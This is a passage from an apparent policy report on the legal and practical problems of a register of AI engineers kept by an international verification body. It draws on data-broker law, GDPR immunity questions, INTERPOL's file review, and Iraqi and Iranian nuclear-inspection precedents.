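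The rule counts the deals between each seller and each buyer separately, but it also prohibits transactions made to evade it, such as buying 900 phone histories from each of five brokers to stay under the threshold. Some data have no threshold, including precise locations at listed government sites and sensitive data that a seller markets as belonging to recent government staff. A vendor that advertised the phone histories of engineers who had just left a federal AI laboratory could break the rule by selling a single record.

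Payment also affects whether sharing data counts as data brokerage. In one of the rule's examples, an American researcher shares genetic data with a colleague in a country of concern while they write a paper together. This is not data brokerage, because neither pays the other. In another example, a foreign university pays for research on condition that it receives the underlying data, and this does count. An American institute that gave phone histories to a verification body without payment might therefore be within the law, but one that had to share them as a condition of a Chinese grant would not be.

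### A body with Chinese members or staff

The rule was written for companies and has no provision on how to treat intergovernmental organisations. A foreign organisation is a covered person if it has its main place of business in China, was formed under Chinese law, or is at least half owned by China or its covered persons. A body in Geneva with the United States and China as equal members would probably not be covered, because it has no shareholders, but the Attorney General could designate it a covered person.

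| Recipient of phone locations from an American broker | Status under the rule |
|---|---|
| Chinese government agency | Country of concern, so the sale is prohibited |
| Verification body based in Shanghai | Covered person, so the sale is prohibited |
| Verification body based in Geneva | Probably not covered, but the sale needs a clause against resale to China |
| Chinese citizen who lives in Geneva and works only for the body | Not covered unless individually designated |
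| Official on loan from a Chinese ministry who remains its employee | Covered person |

The clause against resale would bar the Geneva body from passing the data to China or to covered persons in a further commercial deal. The broker would have to report any known or suspected violation within 14 days. A confidential report that the body sent free to all its members might not count as a commercial deal. But a broker that knew from the start that the Chinese government would receive the data through the body could be accused of evasion, and would probably refuse the sale.

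The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, a separate statute, closes some of these gaps. It forbids data brokers to supply sensitive data, including precise locations, to China or to organisations under its control. The Act sets no minimum number of people, so supplying one engineer's location history is enough to violate it. Its definition of control includes anyone subject to the direction of a person based in China, and lawyers could dispute whether this covers an inspector with a Chinese supervisor.

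The Justice Department's rule restricts the American government less than it restricts brokers, because it exempts the government's official business, including work by its contractors and grantees. A federal agency could therefore buy the data and pass them to the body without breaking the rule. Apart from private lawsuits and platform terms, the main legal limits on the agency would be those on government searches and on the use of its own records.

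### What a treaty would have to change

The Justice Department's rule exempts transfers that an international agreement with the United States requires or authorises, and its examples include agreements with China on tax, customs, criminal investigations and scientific cooperation. A verification agreement that clearly authorised the register would qualify without amending the rule. The 1979 scientific agreement never went through the Senate as a treaty, which suggests that an ordinary executive agreement would be enough.

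An executive agreement cannot normally override a statute, so Congress would probably have to amend the 2024 act before brokers could supply data to a body under Chinese direction. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally prevents federal agencies from disclosing their records about citizens and permanent residents without consent, though an agency can disclose them for certain routine uses it has announced in advance. No treaty can remove the Fourth Amendment's protection for an American engineer's phone history, even if China agreed to hand over the same data about its own engineers.

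Article 38 of China's privacy law also permits transfers abroad on the terms of an international agreement that China has joined, and Article 41 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under such agreements. Article 41 also requires approval, which would have to be standing approval for specified fields; otherwise officials could delay each request until it was useless. China would also need a domestic law or regulation requiring an agency to collect the data, because an agreement on transfers would not by itself provide a legal ground for collection.

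The national-security laws would be harder to adapt. China would have to declare that the register's fields were not state secrets or intelligence when supplied to the body, and that patterns analysts found in them were not secrets either. Engineers would need permission to travel to interviews and written permission to discuss agreed technical subjects, because a truthful answer could otherwise violate export controls. A general promise to cooperate would not protect a data supplier in Shanghai if a different ministry later decided the information was sensitive.

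Both governments could still cut off the data. The US Attorney General can designate a person or organisation as covered at any time, and Article 43 of China's privacy law allows reciprocal measures against countries that discriminate against China over personal information. A dispute about a suspected secret project would give each side a reason to use these powers when inspectors most needed current records. The agreement would therefore have to specify which transfers continue during a dispute and treat a refusal to make them as a separate violation.

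## Which of these rules bind an international verification body

The laws that apply to a staff register depend on who keeps it. A French regulator can fine a company that compiles profiles of engineers, but it normally can't take an international organisation to court. Intelligence agencies have their own rules. Governments that wanted a register could give the work to any of these four collectors:

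| Collector | Main rules | Where an engineer can complain |
|---|---|---|
| International organisation created by treaty | Its treaty and its own data rules; the GDPR binds those in the EU who send it data | The organisation's own reviewers, if it has any |
| National intelligence agency | The constitution and surveillance laws of its country; in Europe, also Article 8 | National courts or a special tribunal; in Europe, then the court in Strasbourg |
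| Private contractor | Privacy laws, website terms and limits on data exports | Data protection regulators and ordinary courts |
| Non-profit institute | Mostly the same, with possible exemptions for research and journalism | Data protection regulators and ordinary courts |

### Contractors and institutes

A private contractor doesn't become immune from lawsuits by working for governments. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that WhatsApp had sued under the CFAA. NSO had argued that it acted for foreign states. An agreement on AI could extend the verification body's immunity to its contractors. Otherwise, LinkedIn could sue a contractor over fake accounts even if the body had asked it to create them.

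An engineer in Paris could complain to the CNIL about a contractor or an institute, or sue either for compensation. An engineer in San Francisco would have fewer options. California's privacy act might let them see what a contractor has inferred about them, but it does not cover non-profits.

Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles personal data only on the body's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties than a controller. It must still keep the data secure and obey the rules on sending it abroad. If it also sold the data to recruiters, it would be the controller for those sales.

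### Immunity from suit

International organisations usually have immunity, so national courts must dismiss cases against them unless they agree to be sued. This stops any one country, especially the host, from controlling an organisation through its judges. A 1946 convention gives the United Nations immunity from "every form of legal process" and protects its documents wherever they are. Other organisations rely on their founding treaties, national laws or agreements with host countries. A verification body in Geneva would negotiate such an agreement with Switzerland, and an engineer could then not use the Swiss courts to make it open its files.

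American law can give such a body less immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover some commercial dealings. An engineer might argue that buying phone histories from an American broker was commercial. The argument could fail because most of the harm would come from the inspectors' use of the data rather than the purchase. The agreement could also grant broader immunity. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York dismissed a claim by Oussama El Omari against INTERPOL, the international police organisation, which had refused to delete his name from its files.

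### The GDPR and international organisations

The GDPR mentions international organisations many times but does not specify whether it binds them. Its definition covers any body that two or more countries set up by agreement, so a small technical body created by the United States and China would qualify.

Kuner's *The GDPR and International Organizations* sets out two interpretations of whether the regulation binds international organisations. Under the first, the regulation treats them like foreign countries, which have their own law, and does not bind them. Under the second, the usual tests of scope apply, because the legislators listed several exemptions and could have included international organisations but did not. Immunity is then a separate question.

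The European Commission prefers the first interpretation. In 2019 it said that the GDPR does not apply to international organisations "even when located in the EU", as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) reminded EU regulators. The ICRC has an interest in the answer because it claims such immunities itself. Kuner finds the Commission's reasoning unconvincing, because immunity normally prevents courts from enforcing a duty but does not remove the duty. Even if Kuner is right, an engineer would gain little, since a regulator still could not collect a fine.

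Funders and suppliers may have more influence over the body than regulators do. Kuner describes "soft enforcement", in which an EU agency makes GDPR standards a condition of funding, or a supplier insists on them in a contract. A verification body that needed European money or servers might have to accept such terms.

The GDPR also regulates the people who send data to international organisations. An AI company in Paris that gave the body its staff list would need a legal ground for sharing it and would have to follow the rules on transfers outside the EU. The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that the recipient protects data about as well as the EU does. McGrath and Campinos (2025) announced in *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos* that in July 2025 the European Patent Organisation became the first international organisation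 to receive one. Inside Privacy's *Adequacy Decision for the European Patent Organisation* explains that data can now go to the organisation without extra safeguards.

A new verification body would probably have to wait years for the same status. Until then, a French ministry could sign an administrative arrangement with it if the arrangement gave engineers enforceable rights. Exceptions also allow transfers for important reasons of public interest. The transfer rules do not apply when people hand over their own data, for example by answering an inspector's questions, and they would probably not apply if the body's own analysts copied public profiles. In practice, the GDPR would therefore restrict the body's access to company records much more than its access to public pages.

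### The UN's principles and an organisation's own rules

Where national law cannot be enforced, an organisation's own rules become the main protection. The United Nations' *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, adopted by a committee of senior UN managers in October 2018, sets out ten principles that broadly resemble the GDPR, including a specified purpose, accuracy and limits on storage. But UN organisations are only "encouraged" to follow them. Under the principles, an organisation's mandate is enough to justify using personal data, and the organisation need not inform people if doing so would frustrate the purpose of that use. A verification body outside the UN system could ignore the principles altogether.

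A more detailed policy for the UN Secretariat (United Nations, 2024) requires an impact assessment when staff process large amounts of personal data or merge several datasets. The staff register would involve both. Anyone may ask whether the Secretariat holds data about them, but they must explain why they think it does and show that their request is well founded. The head of the department concerned decides. A person who disagrees can ask a committee of UN staff to review the decision. The committee makes a recommendation to an under-secretary-general, who makes the final decision.

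Even this limited review is unavailable if a body such as the Security Council or one of its investigative organs directly determines how the data are used. The department must then refuse the request, with no appeal. If the Security Council created the verification body, as it did with the inspectors it sent to Iraq, this exclusion could well cover engineers' data.

### How INTERPOL reviews its files

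INTERPOL has a much stronger system. It circulates police data, including red notices, among nearly 200 countries. A red notice asks police to find someone and hold them for extradition, and governments have sometimes used these notices to pursue critics abroad. A verification body would face a similar risk, because rival governments would supply much of its data about individuals.

People can challenge their entries before the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), which has seven members with expertise in fields such as data protection, human rights and criminal law. The statute that INTERPOL (2016) adopted, as amended in November 2025, and the operating rules of INTERPOL (2017), last revised in March 2026, set out the procedure:

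1. The person files a request through an online portal, free of charge, with a copy of an identity document. A request for deletion must give reasons, in at most ten pages.
2. Within a month, the commission decides whether the request is admissible.
3. The commission forwards the request to INTERPOL's secretariat, which has 45 days to say whether INTERPOL holds data on the person.
4. The commission can ask the country that supplied the data for more information. It then decides, usually on written submissions, whether the data comply with INTERPOL's rules. It can order temporary measures, such as blocking the data, while it considers the case.
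5. It must decide within four months on access, or within nine months on correction or deletion, but can extend these periods. Its decision binds INTERPOL.
6. It sends the decision to the secretariat within a month. The secretariat has another month to delete the data and must promptly tell the countries that received them.

Deletion would take at most a year if everyone met the deadlines, but Grossman Young's *CCF Announces 2026 Session Dates* reports that in 2024 about 70% of access requests and 30% of deletion requests took longer than the statute allows.

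The commission often rules against INTERPOL. *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) says that about 60% of deletion requests concerned data that broke the rules. Some of these were easy cases in which the country never answered the commission's questions. In the harder cases that went to a full session, 65% of the data complied with the rules.

The commission completed 2,717 requests in 2024. The staff register would lead to about a quarter as many if engineers objected at the rate seen in the Polish *Bisnode* case.

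The 2025 amendments had mixed effects. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, welcome the 45-day limit on the secretariat's replies because some had taken six months. But the commission must now wait for the secretariat to finish any compliance check of its own, which has no firm deadline. Grossman's law firm represents people who bring such requests, so the three may see the risks more readily than the benefits.

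The commission also lost its general access to direct messages between member countries and can read them only if it learns of a possible violation or a recipient permits it. Bromund and colleagues cite INTERPOL's 2021 figure of more than 28 million such messages a year. If a verification body copied this rule, governments could exchange suspicions about engineers in messages that its reviewers would rarely see.

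INTERPOL's member countries nominate and elect the commissioners, and all seven seats were due for election in Hong Kong between 30 November and 3 December 2026, according to INTERPOL (2026). A commissioner must withdraw from any case in which their own country supplied the data. If a register relied mostly on American and Chinese data, this rule would exclude American and Chinese reviewers from most cases, so the body would need enough reviewers from other countries.

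### Whether internal review can replace a court

Critics object that immunity leaves people without a remedy, because the organisation that keeps the file also decides complaints about it. Defenders reply that independent reviewers inside the organisation can decide complaints in place of a court. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of this reply in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two men who worked at the European Space Agency through outside firms wanted German courts to recognise them as its employees. The judges allowed Germany to respect the agency's immunity, partly because the men could have gone to its independent appeals board.

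European states that joined an AI agreement would therefore be in a stronger legal position if the verification body offered a reasonable alternative to going to court. But the European Court of Human Rights does not always require one. In 2013 it allowed the Netherlands to uphold the UN's immunity from a lawsuit by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to hold the UN to account.

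People can sometimes challenge what governments do with an organisation's list. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a sanctions list, and the EU froze his assets. The Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him in 2008 because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a proper hearing. The following year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. An engineer could likewise challenge a European government that refused them a visa because of the register, even if the verification body was immune.

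INTERPOL's commission gives written reasons, takes binding decisions and has its own staff, which makes it a plausible alternative to a court. McHenry and Kamara say that an effective remedy also helps protect INTERPOL's immunity, which gives the organisation a practical reason to provide one. But the commission decides only whether data comply with INTERPOL's rules, not whose account of the facts is true. Many disputes about the staff register would be factual, such as whether two records describe the same Zhang Wei, so the register's reviewers would need the power to settle them.

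The reviewers would also need to see the evidence behind a suspicion, but the intelligence-sharing rule that Scher and colleagues recommend could prevent this, since the agency that supplied the information would have to consent. National courts might not do much better, because they often defer to governments about secret evidence. Internal review could correct errors about employers and roles almost as well as a court could, if engineers knew they were on the register. It would be much weaker for notes based on secret intelligence.

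### National intelligence agencies

Governments might prefer to keep their own registers and share only their conclusions. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law, so a French intelligence agency could keep such a register without following the GDPR. Companies that supply the agency with data have less freedom, because the Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders telecom companies to hand over data in bulk for national security. The agency would still have to pass the Article 8 test.

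The register closely fits the British legal category of a bulk personal dataset, which is a collection of data about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. An agency normally needs a warrant to keep one. Since a 2024 amendment, a lighter form of authorisation is enough if people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. Such data might include public job titles but is very unlikely to include a travel history. Engineers could complain free of charge to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but if they lost, the tribunal might not tell them whether a file existed.

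In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 could restrict the papers column. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include freedom of speech and assembly. Published papers, conference talks and political posts can fall under this rule. Agencies may keep such records only if a statute expressly authorises them, the person authorises them, or they are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Intelligence agencies can exempt their files from much of the Act, but not from this rule.

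Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the FBI had to delete a 2004 memo about an anti-war website because the memo was not pertinent to an ongoing law enforcement activity. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., lets an agency keep a record that was pertinent when it was made. Congress could avoid the dispute by authorising the register in a statute. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a Chinese engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa could not rely on it.

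American intelligence agencies have more freedom with public information, which Executive Order 12333, from 1981, lets them collect about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. In May 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework for commercially available data, including data that agencies buy. It directs agencies to identify sensitive data, such as records of people's movements, and apply extra safeguards. Neither document gives an engineer a right to sue.

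China's privacy law covers state agencies too, but Article 35 lets them collect data without telling people if notice would impede their official duties. An engineer in Beijing would therefore probably never learn that a security agency had a file on them.

### National technical means and the rights of individuals

Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own monitoring systems, such as satellites, seismic sensors and signals interception. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's systems or deliberately hide weapons from them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such promises in an Uppsala University dataset of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interference and all seven against concealment were in bilateral treaties.

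Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty protecting this kind of monitoring would be new. That may be too strong, since the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had more than 20 parties, also prohibited interference with such monitoring. The shortage of multilateral precedents still matters for the MIRI draft, which would start with the United States and China and then try to recruit nearly every other country. Two rivals may accept monitoring by each other more readily than monitoring by a hundred governments.

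These clauses were mainly about missiles and other military equipment. A similar clause covering AI staff might stop China from objecting when American agencies intercepted an engineer's calls in Shanghai. But China would give up only its own objection as a state. The right to privacy belongs to the engineer, and a government cannot waive it by signing an agreement with another government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right, although China has signed but not ratified the covenant.

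American and European courts have applied the same principle to agreements between governments. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that an agreement with Britain could not take away the right to a jury trial from an American civilian on a military base there. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it violated passengers' rights to privacy and data protection.

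These rights are harder to enforce against a foreign government. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by an American in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The court found Ethiopia immune because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. An engineer in San Francisco would probably face the same obstacle if Chinese agencies in Beijing intercepted the engineer's messages. A court might apply the Fourth Amendment if American agencies had helped arrange the interception, but it usually would not if they had only received the results.

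## Nuclear inspectors and the names of scientists

Scientists' names became an issue in two disputes over weapons inspections, in Iraq and Iran. In 2002 UN inspectors had a legal right to the names of everyone who had worked on Iraq's banned weapons, but Iraq gave them only a fraction. Iran accuses the IAEA of giving its scientists' names to Israel, which says it killed eleven Iranian scientists in June 2025. Iran has not published proof, but such suspicion can damage inspections even if it is wrong.

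### The names Iraq had to supply

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. The Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002), adopted in November, gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. It entitled the IAEA and a UN commission, UNMOVIC, to the names of everyone who worked or had worked on these programmes. The inspectors could also interview anyone in private, in Iraq or abroad, and help interviewees and their families leave the country.

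On 12 December Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, asked for the list. Iraq delivered more than 500 names on 28 December, according to a joint statement (IAEA, 2002). In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) counted 117 people from the chemical programme, 120 from the biological programme and 156 from the missile programme. The rest had presumably worked on nuclear weapons. Blix called the response inadequate because it left out people Iraq had named in earlier declarations.

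In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003) compared Iraq's roughly 400 chemical, biological and missile names with the more than 3,500 that previous inspectors had collected from interviews, documents and other sources. Iraq had by then added about 80 names, which brought its total to about 14% of the earlier inspectors' count.

Blix wanted the list partly because it could support Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended, if it showed that former weapons scientists now had peaceful jobs. Scientists' testimony could also help fill gaps left by missing documents. In February Iraq named 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) welcomed them as potential witnesses.

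Some Iraqis called the request for names a spy operation. Blix denied this, but Iraq had some reason to be suspicious. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the teams of UNSCOM, the previous inspection commission.

After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, their search teams found old chemical munitions but no active weapons programmes. The thousands of missing names were therefore not a sign of a hidden arsenal. Iraqi officials may have kept poor records, wanted to protect colleagues or withheld information out of habit. A verification body given an incomplete list of AI staff by a government would have the same difficulty telling concealment from carelessness.

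### Why few scientists would speak alone

The right to private interviews was even harder to use. By late January UNMOVIC had asked to see 13 people alone, and none of the interviews had taken place, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. Those who came insisted on a witness, and others wanted to record the conversation. Blix suggested they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would object to. In earlier inspections, Iraqi officials had sat in on interviews and visibly intimidated some scientists, but by 2003 speaking without an official present could bring a scientist under suspicion.

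Three people accepted private interviews in early February, just before Blix visited Baghdad, and he found their answers informative. *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, a chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the war, cites an assessment that Iraq had selected all three. It adds that 22 others had refused, and that any scientist would worry about the authorities learning what they had said.

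This experience is relevant to MIRI's revised draft, which lets an official from a researcher's home state sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct. Blix thought interviews were most credible with no third party present and no recording. The official might protect the researcher from a hostile interviewer, but would also hear everything the researcher said about their own government.

Resolution 1441 was meant to solve this problem by letting scientists take their families abroad for interviews, but by mid-February all the interviews had taken place in Baghdad. An AI agreement could include the same provision. Governments would probably resist it, because an engineer who left with their family might stay abroad and work for a rival.

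### A binding order from the Security Council

Iraq's consent was not legally necessary. The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures on a country when it finds a threat to international peace. The country's duty to comply takes priority over its obligations under other treaties. The inspectors therefore did not need a legal basis under privacy law. The resolution contains no rule on how long they could keep the names or who could see them.

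The Council is unlikely to do the same for AI. A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, and either country could veto a demand for its engineers' names. Iraq was also in an unusually weak position because it had lost a war, accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire and, in the Council's judgment, broken that condition. No country has a similar duty to limit AI training.

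The Council could still act against a third country if the United States and China agreed that it was hiding a dangerous project. Such an order might cover the people on that project, but few of the 5,000 on the staff register. European courts might also insist on a fair hearing for anyone a European government penalised as a result, as the *Kadi* case showed. A register of American and Chinese engineers would need their governments' consent, and Iran's recent history shows that a government can stop cooperating with inspections it has agreed to.

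### The killings of Iranian scientists

Iran accepted IAEA inspections as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency and Western governments say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, counts six killings of scientists before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012. It attributes them to Israel, which did not acknowledge them at the time.

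In June 2025, during a twelve-day war, Israel attacked scientists openly, and its military named eleven it had killed. Iranian media reported other deaths, and the institute identified 19 people in all. Some of the other eight may not have been targets. One was the wife of one of the eleven scientists. Another, the AI specialist Majid Tajan Jari, died after an explosion in a building across from his home.

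Similar names can cause confusion even in a list of the dead. Media reports named Mahdi Zakerian Amiri as one of the scientists, but when the institute searched for him, it found a specialist in international relations. An Iranian government letter instead listed Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, a 33-year-old AI specialist. The institute could not resolve the discrepancy.

Israel's preparations resembled compiling a staff register. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in Jewish World Review's *Operation Narnia details*, found that Israeli analysts listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists and then cut the list to about a dozen. They drew on decades of espionage to compile files on each man's work, movements and home. The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia* cites an Israeli television report that the scientists died in their beds. They had apparently felt safe at home because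 earlier attackers had struck victims walking to their cars after work.

These attacks also killed many people who were not on the list. The Jerusalem Post reports that The Post and Bellingcat confirmed at least 71 civilian deaths, including that of a two-month-old baby. During the war Israel also used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons.

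### Iran's accusations and the evidence

Iran has blamed the IAEA for exposing its scientists since at least 2011. That November, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote that the agency had broken its own rules and made scientists targets by publishing their names in a report. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) notes that the report named only one scientist and that the agency declined to comment on the danger.

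The scientist was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whose name was already public. The UN Security Council's sanctions list, *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025), had included him since March 2007. His entry gives two unconfirmed passport numbers and mentions that Iran had refused to let the IAEA interview him. The list also gives the birthplace and job of another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in 2020. Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010, but Israel killed him in June 2025. There is no evidence that the attackers relied on the list, and a capable intelligence service would have known about such senior people anyway.

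In January 2012 a man on a motorbike attached a bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, a 32-year-old scientist, and killed him. Reuters' *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info* reports that an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews. Ahmadi-Roshan was not on the list. The diplomat said Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. That would mean the inspectors knew who he was, but it does not show that they told anyone.

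A more direct accusation came on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel's attack. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* relays a report by the Iranian news agency Fars, which cited an unnamed intelligence source. The source claimed that secret Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars also alleged that the IAEA had disclosed the names of scientists who later died in attacks. This accusation can only concern earlier killings, because it predates Israel's attack.

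Iran released some of the documents two days later. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) reports that they allegedly record contacts between Rafael Grossi, now the agency's director general, and Israel's former envoy to the agency, including a request for an "immediate meeting" in May 2016. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador at the time, and ambassadors to the same organisation often meet. *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, from the Israeli outlet Ynet, mostly describes the envoy's emails about a university panel. Neither the request nor the emails would show that anyone handed over a scientist's name.

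Iran did not repeat the accusation in its formal complaints. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains four letters that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, wrote between 13 and 22 June. He accuses Grossi of inaction and complicity in the attacks, but not of leaking names. Iran may have wanted to keep intelligence out of letters that every member state would read, but the omission makes the accusation less credible.

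Iranian officials have continued to make similar claims in the media. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of parliament said Grossi had given scientists' names to Israel and could no longer enter Iran. In Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), a November report, Eslami accuses Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies but does not mention scientists' names.

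The agency did not immediately respond to Eslami, and it appears never to have directly answered the accusation about names. Shortly before Fars published its report, Grossi had accused Iran of spying on the agency. *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (Shafaq News, 2025) quotes an agency report citing "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents.

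Israel had many other ways to identify the eleven men. In 2018 its agents had taken an archive of Iran's weapons programme from Tehran, including records of who attended important meetings. Ten of the eleven had known university posts, many had published papers, and the United States had publicly sanctioned at least seven of them.

One of the eleven, Asghar Hashemitabar, does have a documented link to the agency. The institute cites an Associated Press report from December 2011 that Iran had told the IAEA about his nuclear work but would not let inspectors question him. Somebody evidently told the press about this exchange, so information about a named scientist did not stay between Iran and the agency. This does not show who disclosed it or whether the disclosure helped Israel.

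### Confidentiality rules and nuclear accounting

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of inspections, follows a standard text that most countries use. The text forbids the agency to give what it learns to any other country, organisation or person. The agency may share specific information with its Board of Governors and with staff who need it, but only as far as necessary. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, also requires procedures for suspected breaches of confidentiality.

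These rules are weakest when information reaches governments. The Board has representatives of 35 countries, and its reports often leak. On 13 November 2026, the agency sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described its contents the same day. A scientist's name in such a report could become public just as quickly.

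Fortunately, routine inspections do not depend on knowing who the scientists are. A government declares its nuclear sites and how much material each contains. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and check whether the amounts add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Inspectors can check a plant's uranium accounts without a list of its engineers. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.5, they must work out whether measurement error could explain the half-kilogram difference.

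Individuals matter more when the agency investigates weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as designing a detonator. This is why it wanted to interview Fakhrizadeh. But neither the standard agreement nor the Additional Protocol gives inspectors a general right to question scientists in private.

Under an AI agreement, inspectors could check declared chips much as nuclear inspectors check uranium, but enforcing a ban on research would be more like investigating detonator designs. The more an agreement restricted research, the more its inspectors would want to know about individual researchers.

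### Iran's conditions for resuming inspections

On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to the IAEA (2025), the suspension must last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions have been met. IANS (2025), an Indian news agency, quotes an Iranian spokesman who listed the conditions as full guarantees of Iran's sovereignty, its territory, and the safety of its nuclear facilities and scientists.

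The agency cannot give such guarantees. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the agency has no power to restrain a country that attacks another. It is also unclear who Iran thinks should provide the guarantees. RUSI is unconvinced by Iran's claim that the agency's conclusions were political, but warns that other countries may now fear that openness with inspectors helps their enemies choose targets.

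The bombing did far more than the alleged leaks to end cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran attributed the suspension to security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. However, the safety of scientists is now one of the legal conditions for resuming cooperation, and confidentiality remains a concern. When the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme, Iran responded with a letter to the agency stressing that nobody must disclose or misuse what inspectors learn.

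The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they still cannot enter the sites bombed in 2025 or verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Grossi estimates that this is enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran's last regular reports on its nuclear material date from before the war.

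### If the staff register leaked

Most AI engineers are in much less danger than Iran's nuclear scientists were. They work for companies rather than a military programme, and no countries are at war over AI. Some engineers have received threats, but a foreign intelligence service would be more likely to recruit, blackmail or detain them than to kill them. The danger could grow if governments came to see a rival's AI project as a weapon.

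A leak would do more harm through some columns of the register than others:

| Entry | What a leak would add |
|---|---|
| Name and employer | Little about people who publish; more about staff whose companies keep their names private |
| Role | Who would be hardest to replace |
| City and travel | Where to find someone, and when they are abroad |
| Notes on suspected secret work | Whom inspectors are investigating, and possibly who informed them |

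The roles and notes would be especially valuable to a thief because they rank people. Israeli analysts had to choose about a dozen targets from 100 names. Anyone who stole the register could use the inspectors' judgments to make a similar choice from 5,000 names.

Rival governments would supply some of this information and read some of the results, so they would have many opportunities to copy it. They may also be compiling their own lists. Iran, for example, claims to have the names and addresses of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*.

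If someone attacked or detained an engineer on the register, the engineer's government would probably suspect the verification body of leaking information. The body could show records of who had opened the entry, but it could seldom prove that the attacker had got the information elsewhere. The government would also find it hard to prove a leak, because most of the information might be available from papers, LinkedIn or a data broker. The body's immunity would probably prevent a court from settling the matter.

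A government with a secret project could also invent a leak as an excuse to expel inspectors. An agreement could reduce this risk by keeping personal data separate from the rest of the inspection system. A government that suspected a leak could then stop supplying staff records during an independent investigation, but it would still have to let inspectors count its chips.

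## Ethics rules of human-rights investigators

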